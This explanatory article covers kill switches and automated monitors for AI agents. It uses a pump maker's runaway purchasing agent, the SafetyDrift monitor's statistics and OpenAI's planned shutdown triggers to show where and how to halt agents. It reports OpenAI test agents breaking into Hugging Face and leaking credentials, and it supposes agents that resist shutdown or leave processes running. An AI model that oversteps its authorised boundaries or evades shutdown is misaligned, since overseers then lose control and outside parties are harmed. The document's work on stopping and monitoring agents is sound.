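# Automatic shutdown and kill switches for AI systems deployed on several platforms

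## What has to be switched off

An AI kill switch is a partly technical, partly organisational mechanism for quickly halting or restricting an AI system already in operation. Any such interruption counts as a stop, whether it slows the system or shuts it off. Industry has long had equivalents. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions.

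Kill switches for AI became a political issue in 2026. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all users after a US government directive. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. By September, members of Congress from both parties had introduced kill-switch bills, according to USA Today's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*.

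Ben Bergen, who studies deception in AI models at UC San Diego, compared AI services with factory machines in KPBS's *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations* (2026). He noted that a factory machine is easy to stop because it stands in one place and draws on one power source, while an AI service can run in several data centres around the world. Those centres also have backup systems to protect their work during an outage (The Indian Express, 2026). In addition, a working AI system has several parts, different organisations own them, and most of the parts can keep running for a while after another has stopped.

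### The model and the program around it

By "the AI", people usually mean the model, the trained component behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. A language model takes in text and produces text. It has no mailbox or bank account. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous systems, gives the example of e-mail. When someone asks a model to send an e-mail, the model only produces a request. The message is sent only if a program with access to the mail account carries out that request.

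That agent program is ordinary software running a loop. It sends the model a description of the task and the available tools, reads the reply, performs any action the reply requests, reports the result to the model and repeats. The model and the loop together make an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools over many steps with little supervision. The program also holds the credentials (passwords, keys or tokens) that let it use an account or service. In practice, the program is often several pieces of software, one driving the model and others connecting it to each tool.

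This split between model and program helps anyone who has to stop an agent. A model may well produce text that amounts to resisting its own shutdown, but the text has no effect unless the program acts on it. Whatever the model produces, people can stop the program by conventional means, such as cancelling its credentials, closing its account or cutting its connection.

The program that runs an agent (the "harness", in industry jargon) can do without any particular model. If it loses its connection to OpenAI, it can call Anthropic, then a model on a private cloud, then a Chinese one. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, compared the model to an actor who can be replaced by an understudy, and the harness to the stage and the script. He told USA Today that a real stop therefore has to target the harness, and that only shutting down the internet would guarantee success,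 because a harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code and can run anywhere. That seems too pessimistic for most agents. A copied harness still needs a model that will answer it and credentials that outside services will accept, so it can be stopped at either point.

### A purchasing agent

In an invented example, a company that makes water pumps has put an AI agent in charge of buying parts. The agent program runs on servers that the company rents from one cloud operator. The model belongs to an AI developer, which serves it from a second cloud to the pump maker and thousands of other customers. The developer is the provider (the organisation that supplies the model), and the pump maker is the deployer (the one that puts it to use). The program holds credentials for a company mailbox and a payments account. When there is a lot to do, it also starts helper agents, one to collect quotations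 and another to chase late deliveries. Each helper is a separate loop that makes its own calls to the model and may run on a different server from the main program.

The pump maker's agent is one deployment, meaning a single running installation under a particular operator. The same model has many other deployments, and customers may reach it through several platforms, such as the developer's own interface or a cloud company's model catalogue.

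One night, a misplaced decimal point in the stock file causes the agent to order a hundred times as many bearings as the company needs. By the time an employee notices, four orders have gone out and one payment has cleared. Two more payments are waiting in the program's queue, and a helper agent is writing to other suppliers.

Ownership is often less clear than this. If the pump maker had bought the agent as a feature of its business software, it would be unclear whether the vendor or the pump maker's head of IT should shut it down. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises this question but does not answer it. Many companies also could not map everything their own agent depends on. An application on a server in Frankfurt may call a model hosted elsewhere and rely on identity and monitoring services in several other jurisdictions, a software executive writes in TechRadar's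 *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*.

### Six places to stop it

Perez identifies six sites at which somebody could halt a running agent. The table applies them to the pump maker.

| Site | Who usually controls it | What a stop there achieves | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The provider | No new output, so no new purchasing decisions | Instructions the program already has, including the two queued payments |
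| The interfaces to tools and services | The deployer | The program loses the mailbox or the payments account | The program itself, which may retry, use another tool or find another route |
| The program's server | The deployer or its cloud operator | The main program ends | The model, for everyone else who calls it; helpers on other servers; any copy of the program that starts elsewhere |
| The model's servers | The provider | The model stops answering requests sent to those machines | The program, along with tool calls it has already issued |
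| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | The model loses the hardware it runs on | For now, almost everything, because export controls govern who may acquire chips and not whether the chips run |
| The power supply | The utility or the data centre | The machines in one place go dark | Machines elsewhere, and everything the agent has already done in other systems |

In the bearings case, no single shutdown measure stops everything. If the provider cuts off the model, the queued payments still go out, because the program needs no further output from the model to send them. If the company revokes the payments credential (cancels it before it expires), those payments fail, but the program can still use the mailbox to order on credit. Shutting down the program's server stops both the payments and the orders, but the helper on the other server keeps writing to suppliers. To stop all of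 this activity, the company has to act at at least two sites and then find the helper.

Stopping the model and switching off its servers have nearly the same effect on the pump maker, since replies stop either way. But a provider can stop the model's output for just one account, whereas switching off the servers ends the service for every customer they support.

Shutting down AI systems at the processor is mostly a proposal so far. Perez describes designs in which a chip would work only while a manufacturer or regulator kept renewing its authorisation, like a lease, at set intervals. A system built on such leases fails closed, which means that it stops if it loses its signal or connection. Most software today fails open and keeps running until it receives an order to stop. The difference matters a good deal when nobody can find the system they want to stop, because a lease expires anyway.

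Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that a kill switch that cuts the power to a building or a data centre "could be trivially easy". But cutting power to the data centre that runs the pump maker's model would also interrupt other customers' work, and it would not switch off the pump maker's program, which runs in a different building. A sudden loss of power may also corrupt the logs that investigators would need to work out what the agent did.

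Perez warns that the list of six sites is not complete and that their numbering is not a shutdown sequence. The Hugging Face incident exposed another site, the channel the agents used to communicate with each other. In the pump maker's case, that would be the task list the main program shares with its helpers. Freezing it would stop the helpers from receiving new work, but they could still finish the work they already had.

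None of these stops reverses the four orders or the cleared payment. Perez classes sent messages, placed orders, database entries and altered records separately, as effects that no interruption at any site will undo. This is why it is important to reach a safe state, in which a halted system does no further harm, including through work it had already started. If a purchasing agent's server is dead but two of its payment instructions are still live, the agent has stopped without reaching a safe state.

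Another problem is that the pump maker's staff, who are the most likely to notice that the orders are absurd, can act only on the company's own tools and program. To the provider, a request for fifty thousand bearings looks much like a request for five hundred, and the firms that own the other four sites cannot see that anything is wrong. Perez considers this mismatch between who can recognise a danger and who can halt it the central difficulty with agents, ahead of any shortage of switches.

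### Levels, owners and actions

The CSET guide makes a similar division in different terms. Its intervention levels range from hardware and physical infrastructure up to software and communications. Each level has one or more intervention owners, the parties with technical control over the switch, who need not be the developer or owner of the AI. Each level also allows several intervention actions.

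CSET's guide also considers how broadly a stop applies, which Perez's six sites leave out. At the network level, an owner can block a single internet address or sever the connections among many. At the infrastructure level, an owner can disconnect anything from one chip to an entire data centre. A plan to "cut the power" or "block the network" therefore needs to specify how much, since the narrow version may inconvenience one customer and the broad version thousands. CSET also treats the network as a separate level, which Perez does not. The guide cautions that its levels do not map cleanly onto the layers of real AI technology, and the same could fairly be said of Perez's six sites.

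Feldgoise and colleagues want anyone issuing a stop order to first establish where the incident originates, which action would end it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. The pump maker can answer all of these questions. The incident originates in its own program, and revoking two credentials would contain most of it. The company and its payments service hold the controls. To verify that the stop worked, an employee can watch the payments account for new transactions and the provider's usage records for helpers that are still calling the model. If an agent has left its contained environment without its deployer's knowledge, nobody can answer even the first question. CSET expects that such an incident may need a combination of broader stops and more coordination among their owners.

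### Grades of stop

Stops differ in severity as well as in place and width. Four grades cover most of what providers and deployers can do:

- Throttling slows a system without closing it. The pump maker might limit its agent to five orders an hour, or the provider might limit how many requests the program can make.
- Suspending one capability or one user takes away a part and leaves the rest. The agent loses the payments tool and goes on collecting quotations, or the provider blocks the pump maker's account and nobody else's.
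- Withdrawing access closes the model to all its users, although the provider could still run it internally. Anthropic's June withdrawal was of this kind.
- Full shutdown ends the operation of the system itself, for the provider as well as for its customers.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an earlier version of this scale, sorting a developer's options into restrictions on users, limits on frequency, restrictions on capabilities, restrictions on uses, and shutdown. One of its scenarios shows why limits on frequency can be especially effective against agents. An imaginary developer raises the number of requests that users may make per hour, which makes agents practical that used to stall a few minutes into each hour. After some of these agents are used in a destabilisation campaign and in the theft of trade secrets, the developer restores the old limit for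 everyone except safety-critical customers that it has approved in advance. A chatbot user would hardly notice such a limit, but it stalls an agent that calls the model hundreds of times for one task.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses much the same graduated measures. Congressman Lieu's office says it would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or fully shut down a system. The bill's text is slightly weaker. It would require developers to be able to stop the model from running, end or suspend users' access, and shut the technology down, but it lists throttling among the measures that the Secretary of Homeland Security must consider requiring. That list also includes moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the system, which limits the harm caused by the shutdown itself.

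"Shutdown", the most severe response, has no single agreed meaning. O'Brien and colleagues say it can extend to destroying the model. The bill would instead require a company under a stop order to preserve the model's trained parameters and its operating records. Preservation seems the better default except in extreme cases, since investigators will want the evidence and the order may prove mistaken.

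Completely shutting down one AI agent can disrupt fewer people than partly limiting a model that many customers use. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* gives the example of a financial agent that routes transactions wrongly. The company disables the agent and blocks all its access to other software until it has restored the last configuration known to work. This would affect few people outside the company, whereas a provider that halved the speed of its model for every customer would disrupt far more.

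All of this assumes that someone controls the system and will carry out the order. Disconnecting users from a data centre is fairly simple, but stopping a system on a local device requires outside access that the owner has not disabled, as Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* notes. The hardest case is an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models from their scheme because they consider restrictions on them largely unenforceable.

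The usefulness of a kill switch therefore depends on its trigger, its coverage and whether the activity can migrate. The trigger is the condition or evidence that prompts a person or an automatic system to act. It has to catch the order for fifty thousand bearings without halting every large order. The stop then has to reach every relevant deployment, through platforms and companies that answer to different people. Coverage is the share of the relevant activity that it reaches. Migration happens when the halted activity resumes in a deployment that the stop does not cover. For example, if the provider cuts off the pump maker's model, the program might switch to an open-weight copy on a server in the company's own basement, and the provider would see only an inactive account.

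## How a trigger is defined

Suppose the pump maker wants to make sure that its purchasing agent never again orders fifty thousand bearings by mistake. "Stop the agent if an order looks far too big" is a reasonable instruction for an employee, but a program cannot apply it, and two employees might apply it differently. A trigger precise enough to use has five parts:

- The signal is the quantity to watch. The company could divide the size of each order by the average it bought of that part over the past year.
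- The threshold is the value at which the signal counts as a breach, say ten times the average.
- The persistence rule sets how long or how often a breach must continue before anything happens. For an absurd order, once is enough.
- The response is the action that follows, from holding one order to ending the agent program.
- The decider is the person or program that chooses the response. The agent program could hold the order by itself and leave the purchasing manager to release or cancel it.

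Even a good signal is of little use without a response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, the Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026) adds a second alert on 5 July and notes that the evaluations continued after both. Crossing the tool's alert threshold, whatever it was, therefore did not halt the agents.

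Perez distinguishes what evidence justifies a stop from who may order one. In practice, a company may comply with an order while disputing the evidence for it, as Anthropic did with the June 2026 directive. Anthropic argued that the bypass of its models' safeguards was narrow and already known.

### ServiceNow's published switch

ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) specifies an automatic switch for agents that work on office records, such as reports of IT faults. A customer writes a start rule, which launches an agent whenever a record meets some condition. Confusingly, ServiceNow also calls this rule a "trigger". If the condition is badly written, the same record can launch the agent repeatedly, and the customer pays for every launch.

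| Part | ServiceNow's default |
|---|---|
| Signal | How often one record launches the same agent task within 24 hours |
| Threshold | Five launches by one record, with at least 25 different records reaching that number |
| Persistence rule | Three consecutive days |
| Response | A warning e-mail each day; in "enforce" mode, the switch also disables the start rule on the third day |
| Decider | A program that runs once a day |

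Customers can adjust all the thresholds and choose the mode. ServiceNow's default mode only sends the e-mails. The switch doesn't turn anything off unless the customer selects "enforce".

With the default settings, the switch disables a faulty start rule after three days on which at least 25 records each launch the agent at least five times. By then the rule has launched at least 375 conversations. A single record that launches the agent a thousand times a day never counts as a breach, because 24 other records would also have to reach five launches. Turning a disabled rule back on resets the count to day one, so a customer who does this without repairing the rule can expect another few days of charges.

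This is reasonable for the problem ServiceNow had in mind, a bill that grows for no benefit, but it would be useless against faster harm. The pump maker's four orders went out in one night, probably before the first e-mail. An agent may need only one launch to delete a database or send a customer list to a stranger. Shortening the 24-hour window would help little as long as the program that checks it runs once a day.

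### Limits, forbidden actions, patterns and silence

ServiceNow's switch is a rate limit. Such limits count things like requests, money, running time or helper agents. They are easy to run because nobody has to judge what the agent is trying to do. They can also catch unforeseen faults that use a lot of whatever is being counted. But they miss harm that takes only a few actions. A limit of five orders an hour, for example, would have let all four of the mistaken bearings orders through. They also tend to go off by mistake on busy days.

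A forbidden-action trigger responds to a single event, such as the purchasing agent trying to pay an account that is not on the approved list, or an agent in a sealed test environment trying to reach the internet. This works well for actions that are never legitimate, but few actions are. For example, whether it is safe to send an e-mail depends on what the agent read beforehand. *Proactive Runtime Enforcement of LLM Agent Safety via Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) argues that reactive rule-enforcement systems such as *AgentSpec* typically respond only when unsafe behaviour is imminent or has already happened. It proposes estimating the risk of reaching an unsafe state and intervening once the estimate passes a user-set threshold.

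That proposal is a pattern trigger, which depends on many steps taken together. OpenAI describes a simpler use of the idea, a monitor that reviews an agent's whole course of action for signs that it is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

The remaining kind of trigger fires when an expected signal, such as the renewal of a lease, does not arrive. It still works if the monitor has crashed or someone has cut the connection, either of which would disable most other triggers. But an ordinary network fault looks the same as an emergency. The expected signal can also be a human reply. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says it is building a system that would end an evaluation if staff paged about an alert do not respond within a short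 time.

### Predicting a violation from earlier steps

Pattern triggers are the hardest to specify because somebody has to decide which sequences of actions matter. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built one simple enough to follow step by step. Their example is an agent that reads customer records, saves a working file and e-mails a summary to the team. Each step is ordinary, but if the e-mail contains the raw records, the agent has leaked personal data.

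After every step, the monitor updates three readings: the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far (five levels), the most powerful type of tool it has used (four levels), and how far its actions can be undone (three levels). Twelve rules sort the 60 possible combinations into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. An agent that has read credentials is at "elevated". If it then makes a network request that can't be undone, such as sending an e-mail, it reaches "violated" and stays there.

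To find out how agents move between these levels, Dhodapkar and Pishori ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet through 40 simulated tasks, several times each, for 357 runs in all. They used 285 of the runs to estimate a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next level depends only on the present one. From "mild", 74% of steps stayed at "mild", 13% rose to "elevated" and 13% went straight to "violated". From "elevated", 7% of steps led to "violated". The chance that an agent at "mild" commits a violation within two steps is therefore:

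0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07) ≈ 24%

The three terms stand for an immediate violation, a violation after one more step at "mild", and a violation after a step at "elevated". The chance of a violation rises to 46% within five steps.

That average combines tasks with very different risks. In research and communication tasks, an agent at "mild" has an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance is below 5% from any level. The monitor therefore keeps a separate table of probabilities for each kind of task. It looks up the probability for the agent's current level in under a microsecond and intervenes if that probability is above a set threshold.

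Dhodapkar and Pishori tested the monitor on the remaining 72 runs, 38 of which contained a violation. It detected 94.7% of the violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the harmless runs. For comparison, they asked a second language model to judge each step in isolation, and it detected 52.6% of the violations, with false alarms on 38.2% of the harmless runs. When they gave that model the three most recent actions as context, it still detected only 57.9% of the violations, and false alarms rose to 47.1%.

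These results are encouraging, but they come from a small test in a simulated environment. The 95% confidence intervals run from 83% to 99% for detection and from 5% to 27% for false alarms. The classifier records which tool the agent used but not what it sent, so an e-mail with all the personal details properly removed can still count as a leak. The same classification method produces both the monitor's readings and the labels used to score it, so the test partly measures the classifier's consistency with itself.

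A bigger problem is that the type of task alone predicts violations about as well as the monitor does. In the paper's totals, all 100 research and communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the 157 technical runs did. Raising an alarm on every run in the first two groups, and on no technical run, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%), with false alarms on 20 of the 171 harmless runs (12%). The experiment is therefore decent evidence that some kinds of task are much riskier than others, but weaker evidence that the monitor can tell a dangerous run from a harmless run of the same kind.

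Dhodapkar and Pishori also calculate that every agent will eventually commit a violation if it runs unsupervised forever. This follows because risk levels in their model can rise but never fall, and they caution that real agents finish their tasks and stop.

### Why most alarms can be false

More than half of the runs in the *SafetyDrift* test contained a violation. Dangerous runs are presumably much rarer in most real services, so an alarm there would be less likely to indicate a dangerous run.

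Take an invented service that handles 1,000,000 agent runs a day, 10 of them dangerous. Its detector has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it raises an alarm on 95% of dangerous runs, and it raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it produces:

- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alarms
- 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

Only 9.5 of about 1,009.5 alarms are real, or 0.94%. The detector rarely flags a harmless run, but harmless runs outnumber dangerous ones by 100,000 to one, so false alarms still far outnumber real ones. If one run in a hundred were dangerous, over 90% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

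In *SafetyDrift*'s test, 36 of the monitor's 40 alarms were correct. In this service, where 10 runs in a million are dangerous, the same error rates would produce about 118,000 false alarms a day, and roughly one alarm in 12,500 would be real.

False alarms also take up reviewers' time. If each of the 1,009 alarms takes ten minutes to review, the service needs about 21 people working eight-hour days on nothing else, and they may well start to skim.

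Adding a second detector can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose it has the same error rates, makes its mistakes independently, and the service acts only when both detectors raise an alarm. About 9 of the 10 dangerous runs set off both (10 × 0.95 × 0.95). Of the 1,000 harmless runs that set off the first detector, only about one also sets off the second. The share of alarms that are real rises from under 1% to about 90%, but the service misses about one dangerous run a day instead of one every two days.

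The result of that calculation depends almost entirely on the detectors making independent errors. Two detectors that read the same log, or were trained on the same examples, are likely to make the same mistakes. Both may flag an authorised security test as an attack, for example. If the second detector repeats 10% of the first one's false alarms, 100 remain each day, and only about 8% of joint alarms are real. If it repeats half of them, under 2% of joint alarms are real, which is hardly better than with one detector alone.

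OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a staged version of this design. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a short piece of text) and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing to examine the agent's actions and its available reasoning. Because the stages use partly different evidence, their errors may be less correlated than those of two programs reading the same log. But the investigators examine only what the detectors pass on, so they don't check a dangerous run that the detectors miss. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

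A service can also act when either of two detectors raises an alarm. If their errors are independent, the chance of missing a dangerous run falls from 1 in 20 to 1 in 400, but false alarms double to about 2,000 a day. OpenAI's technical report leans towards this kind of protection, calling for several independent controls for each security objective so that agents would have to get past all of them at once. Adding a detector can reduce either missed dangers or needless stops, and the designer has to choose which matters more.

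### When an alarm justifies a stop

An alarm that is wrong 99% of the time can still justify shutting down an agent, depending on how much would be lost by stopping it and by letting it run. Let p be the probability that a run is dangerous once the alarm has gone off, C the loss from a needless stop, and L the loss that a stop averts if the danger is real.

If the service stops the run, it wastes C whenever the run was harmless, for an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. If it lets the run continue, it loses L whenever the run was dangerous, for an expected cost of p × L. Stopping is the cheaper choice when:

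p × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + L)

With C at $10,000 and L at $1 million, the threshold is 10,000 / 1,010,000, or 0.99%. In the example, 0.94% of alarms are real, which is just below the threshold, so the service should let the runs continue. Stopping every run that sets off an alarm would waste about $10 million a day on harmless runs and avert $9.5 million in losses.

This margin is too narrow to rely on, because no company knows its potential losses to within 10%. If L were $1.1 million, the threshold would fall to 0.90% and the service should stop the runs. The formula is more useful for showing that the threshold falls as the possible loss grows, which is why Dhodapkar and Pishori suggest a lower threshold for a medical agent than for a coding assistant. They treat the choice of threshold as a policy decision, separate from the model that predicts the risk.

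L also includes only what the stop can still prevent. If half the harmful activity is in deployments that the stop does not reach, L drops to $500,000 and the threshold rises to almost 2%. Poor coverage therefore weakens the case for stopping, unless someone can arrange a wider stop.

A cheaper response has a lower threshold. Suppose the service can pause a run for a few minutes at a cost of $500, and that the pause prevents the same $1 million loss for as long as it lasts. The threshold for pausing is then about 0.05%, well below the 0.94% probability that an alarm is real. The service should therefore pause on every alarm, use the time to collect more evidence, and shut the run down only if the probability of danger rises above the threshold for a shutdown. If a second, independent detector agrees, the probability is around 90%, which easily justifies a shutdown. If a reviewer finds that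 an authorised security test caused the alarm, the run resumes and the service has lost $500.

This is the reason for graded responses. *SafetyDrift* allows for several: the monitor can block one action, insert a warning into the agent's instructions, wait for a person's approval or suggest a safer alternative. The argument holds only if pausing causes little disruption and contains the harm. A pause that leaves the pump maker's two payments in the queue will soon meet neither condition.

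### The cost of waiting

A persistence rule reduces false alarms by waiting until a limit has been breached several days in a row. If harmless activity breaches the limit on one day in 20, and the days are independent, the chance of a breach on three given consecutive days is one in 8,000. In practice, busy days cluster around the end of a quarter or a product launch, so the improvement is likely to be smaller.

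Meanwhile, the loss that a stop can prevent shrinks. Suppose a dangerous run causes $1 million of damage evenly over ten hours. After four hours, a stop can save only $600,000, and the threshold for stopping has risen from 0.99% to 1.64%. Waiting is worthwhile only if the evidence improves faster than the remaining loss declines, and even then somebody has to accept the damage done during the wait.

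The safest way to avoid false alarms is to wait until the harm is unmistakable. Some proposed laws partly do this. The AI Kill Switch Act's triggering events include ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, but also attempts to evade a shutdown order.

At the opposite extreme, *SafetyDrift* gives 3.7 steps of warning. If each step takes ten seconds, that is 37 seconds, too little time to wake an engineer. A program therefore has to make at least the initial decision, and by the reasoning above it should usually pause the agent. Lowering the monitor's threshold catches more violations but also interrupts more harmless runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori found the best compromise with the threshold at a predicted risk of about 40% to 50%, where the monitor detected over 90% of violations and kept false alarms below 15%.

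OpenAI's current procedure for its own training and testing allows more time. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which makes sense when a pause causes little disruption and the possible loss is large.

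An agent can still do a lot in an hour. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, its agents uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC on 11 July, and credentials from Hugging Face were on the agents' shared message board by 05:04. A team paged at the moment of the upload could have kept to the 30-minute rule and still been too late. OpenAI says there were earlier signs, and estimates that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate was made with hindsight and assumes that the team would have acted on the page, which did not happen with the alerts of June and July.

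### What would set off OpenAI's automated shutdown

OpenAI intends to rely less on people for shutdowns. In a letter that Casar dates to 31 August 2026, the company told House Democrats that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities" for AI systems. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) adds that OpenAI promised to monitor more closely which digital tools its systems access and which steps they follow. These are signals to monitor, but the Reuters account gives no threshold or other condition that would cause a shutdown.

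The technical report that OpenAI published five days before the letter is more specific. It describes a planned framework of triggers graded by severity and names three behaviours that the framework will cover:

- attempts to get around a boundary
- unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs
- circumvention of another organisation's security controls

The framework will specify which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each level of severity requires. OpenAI is also developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or type of test. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that the end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, but that people still make the decision for now. The article's description of the framework omits an important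 detail, which is how severe a problem must be before shutdown no longer requires a human decision.

Casar called the letter insufficient, mainly because OpenAI had not released its logs of the incident. He also lists unanswered questions, including how many times in the past year a model in use inside the company acted outside its authorised boundary. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) makes the same complaint about Anthropic. Dividing the number of boundary violations by the total number of runs would give a rough base rate, which outsiders need to estimate how many of an automated switch's alarms would be real.

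## Halting one agent and the work it has started

Once a trigger has fired, somebody has to carry out the stop. On the night of the bearings orders, the pump maker's purchasing agent still has two payments in its queue and a helper at work on another server. If the company decides to shut the agent down completely, a sensible order is:

1. Block new calls to the model. This prevents new purchasing decisions during the rest of the shutdown. If the company skips this step, the agent may respond to a failed payment by looking for another way to pay. If the block comes in the middle of a task that needs several replies, it can leave an order placed but missing from the stock file.
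2. Revoke the agent's credentials. Otherwise the two queued payments will still go out. But if the agent's credential is the only way into the account, revoking it too early leaves nobody able to look up or cancel what the agent has submitted. Staff need a separate credential for this.
3. Cancel tool calls and scheduled jobs. If nobody cancels the agent's early-morning stock check, it will run as usual and may reorder the bearings. If the company cancels jobs before it has blocked the model, the agent can simply issue them again.
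4. Stop the helper agents. Otherwise the helper keeps writing to suppliers. If the main program is still acting on the model's replies at this point, it may start a replacement.
5. Disable automatic restart. Many cloud services restart a program that exits unexpectedly, so a new copy could appear within seconds and read the same faulty stock file. If the company disables restarts too early, a program that crashes during the earlier steps stays down with its cancellations unfinished.
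6. End the program. A program left running can resume work as soon as somebody restores its access. Ending it too early may destroy the only list of its helpers and pending jobs, if that list was in the program's memory.
7. Preserve the logs. Without them, nobody can tell the next morning which suppliers received an order. A copy made too early leaves out the shutdown itself, so the company should save the contents of memory before step 6 and complete the record afterwards.
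8. Confirm that nothing is running. If the company skips this check, it is relying on every earlier step having worked. If it checks too early, it can miss a payment instruction that has left one system and not yet arrived at the next.

This order is only a default. If a payment is about to leave, revoking the payments credential should come first.

Also, ending a program may not end the other programs it has started. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) compared several agent programs and found that those for Claude and Gemini left background processes running, while OpenAI's Codex cleaned them up. One remedy, described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), is to end the whole process group, meaning the program and the processes it started on the same machine. This would not stop the helper on the other server.

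*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design decisions for agent programs, gives two examples of badly timed stops. If someone kills a program just after it has taken a lock (exclusive use of a resource) and before it is ready to handle a stop signal, the command it started keeps running and the lock stays in place. If a stop arrives while a program is waiting to retry a request, the program may treat it as an ordinary failure, which usually means trying again.

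The catalogue also requires that a stop withdraw every open request for human approval. Otherwise, the purchasing manager might approve last night's request from her phone and release a payment the company thought it had stopped.

### Why an abrupt stop can do harm

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop according to what happens to the power. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises them for users of the company's robot arms. The last column below is an analogy and not part of the standard.

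| Category | What happens to the machine | Nearest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off immediately | Someone kills the program without warning |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then power goes off | The program finishes or backs out of its current action, then loses its credentials and ends |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and power stays on | The program pauses but keeps its memory and credentials |

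A machine may coast for a while after its power is cut, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns users to keep people away until it has stopped. A controlled stop can be quick. The IRC5, a controller for industrial robots, uses the robot's own motors to brake it and cuts the power after about one second, according to *Protective stop and emergency stop*.

According to a motor manual from JVL, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine. Category 2 leaves the machine powered and does not qualify, presumably because the machine could move again. The software equivalent of category 2 is what TechTarget calls a session quarantine, which suspends a task or a queue of transactions without crashing the agent. However, if the paused agent's credentials still work, a single command can resume it.

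In a chemical plant, the order of a shutdown matters even more. Perez explains that the running process controls heat, pressure and reactive material, and that an abrupt halt can release them all at once. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed sequence. The automatic safety system also has to bring the plant to a defined safe state, and such systems commonly fail closed.

Perez also describes a stop that left a train in a dangerous state. On 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut off its fuel and, following the railway's instructions, its electrical breakers. The air pressure leaked away and the train rolled about seven miles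 downhill into Lac-Mégantic, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

An agent's program can play the same role as that locomotive. Suppose the pump maker's accounts system pays every invoice that the purchasing agent has not rejected. Shutting down the agent then removes the only check on invoices, so the accounts system starts paying the bad ones.

### A safe state halfway through a payment

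The purchasing agent is in a safe state when no pending action can take effect without a new decision by a person, every action already started has a known outcome, and other people can use the systems the agent was changing.

If the stop arrives while the program is sending a payment, what the company has to do depends on how far the payment has got:

- The instruction is still in the program's queue. Deleting it is enough.
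- The payments service has received the instruction but has not confirmed it. The company doesn't know whether the money has moved, and a restarted agent that finds no confirmation may pay again. Staff have to look up the payment by its reference number and block any retry until they know the answer.
- The payment has cleared. The company needs an accurate record that it did, and can then pursue a refund separately.

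A change within one database is usually easier to halt safely. Most databases let a program group several changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the program stops partway through, the database discards the partial change.

Work that spans two systems has no such protection by default. If a payment clears and the program stops before it marks the invoice as paid, the invoice still looks unpaid and the agent will pay it again when it next runs. This can happen even when the payments service and the invoice database are both working correctly.

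*Cordon* (2026) proposes holding back an agent's external actions until a check has compared them with the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy. If a stop arrives before the actions are released, the system discards them along with any local changes. After a failure, its records show which actions took effect, which are pending, which it abandoned and which it has since compensated for. With this design, the two queued payments would still have been drafts when the employee noticed the problem. The drawback is delay, since every external action has to wait for the check.

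### Cancelling, reversing and compensating

Cancelling an action stops it before it takes effect. Reversing an action restores things to exactly how they were. Compensating for an action means taking a new one to make up for it, often with some loss.

*Atomix* (2026) illustrates the range with an agent that books a trip. If the flight booking fails, the agent can get a refund for the flight hold and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it cannot recall the confirmation e-mail. The pump maker can similarly cancel the two queued payments and reverse the agent's edits to the stock file. It can only compensate for the four orders, by asking the suppliers to take them back, perhaps for a restocking fee.

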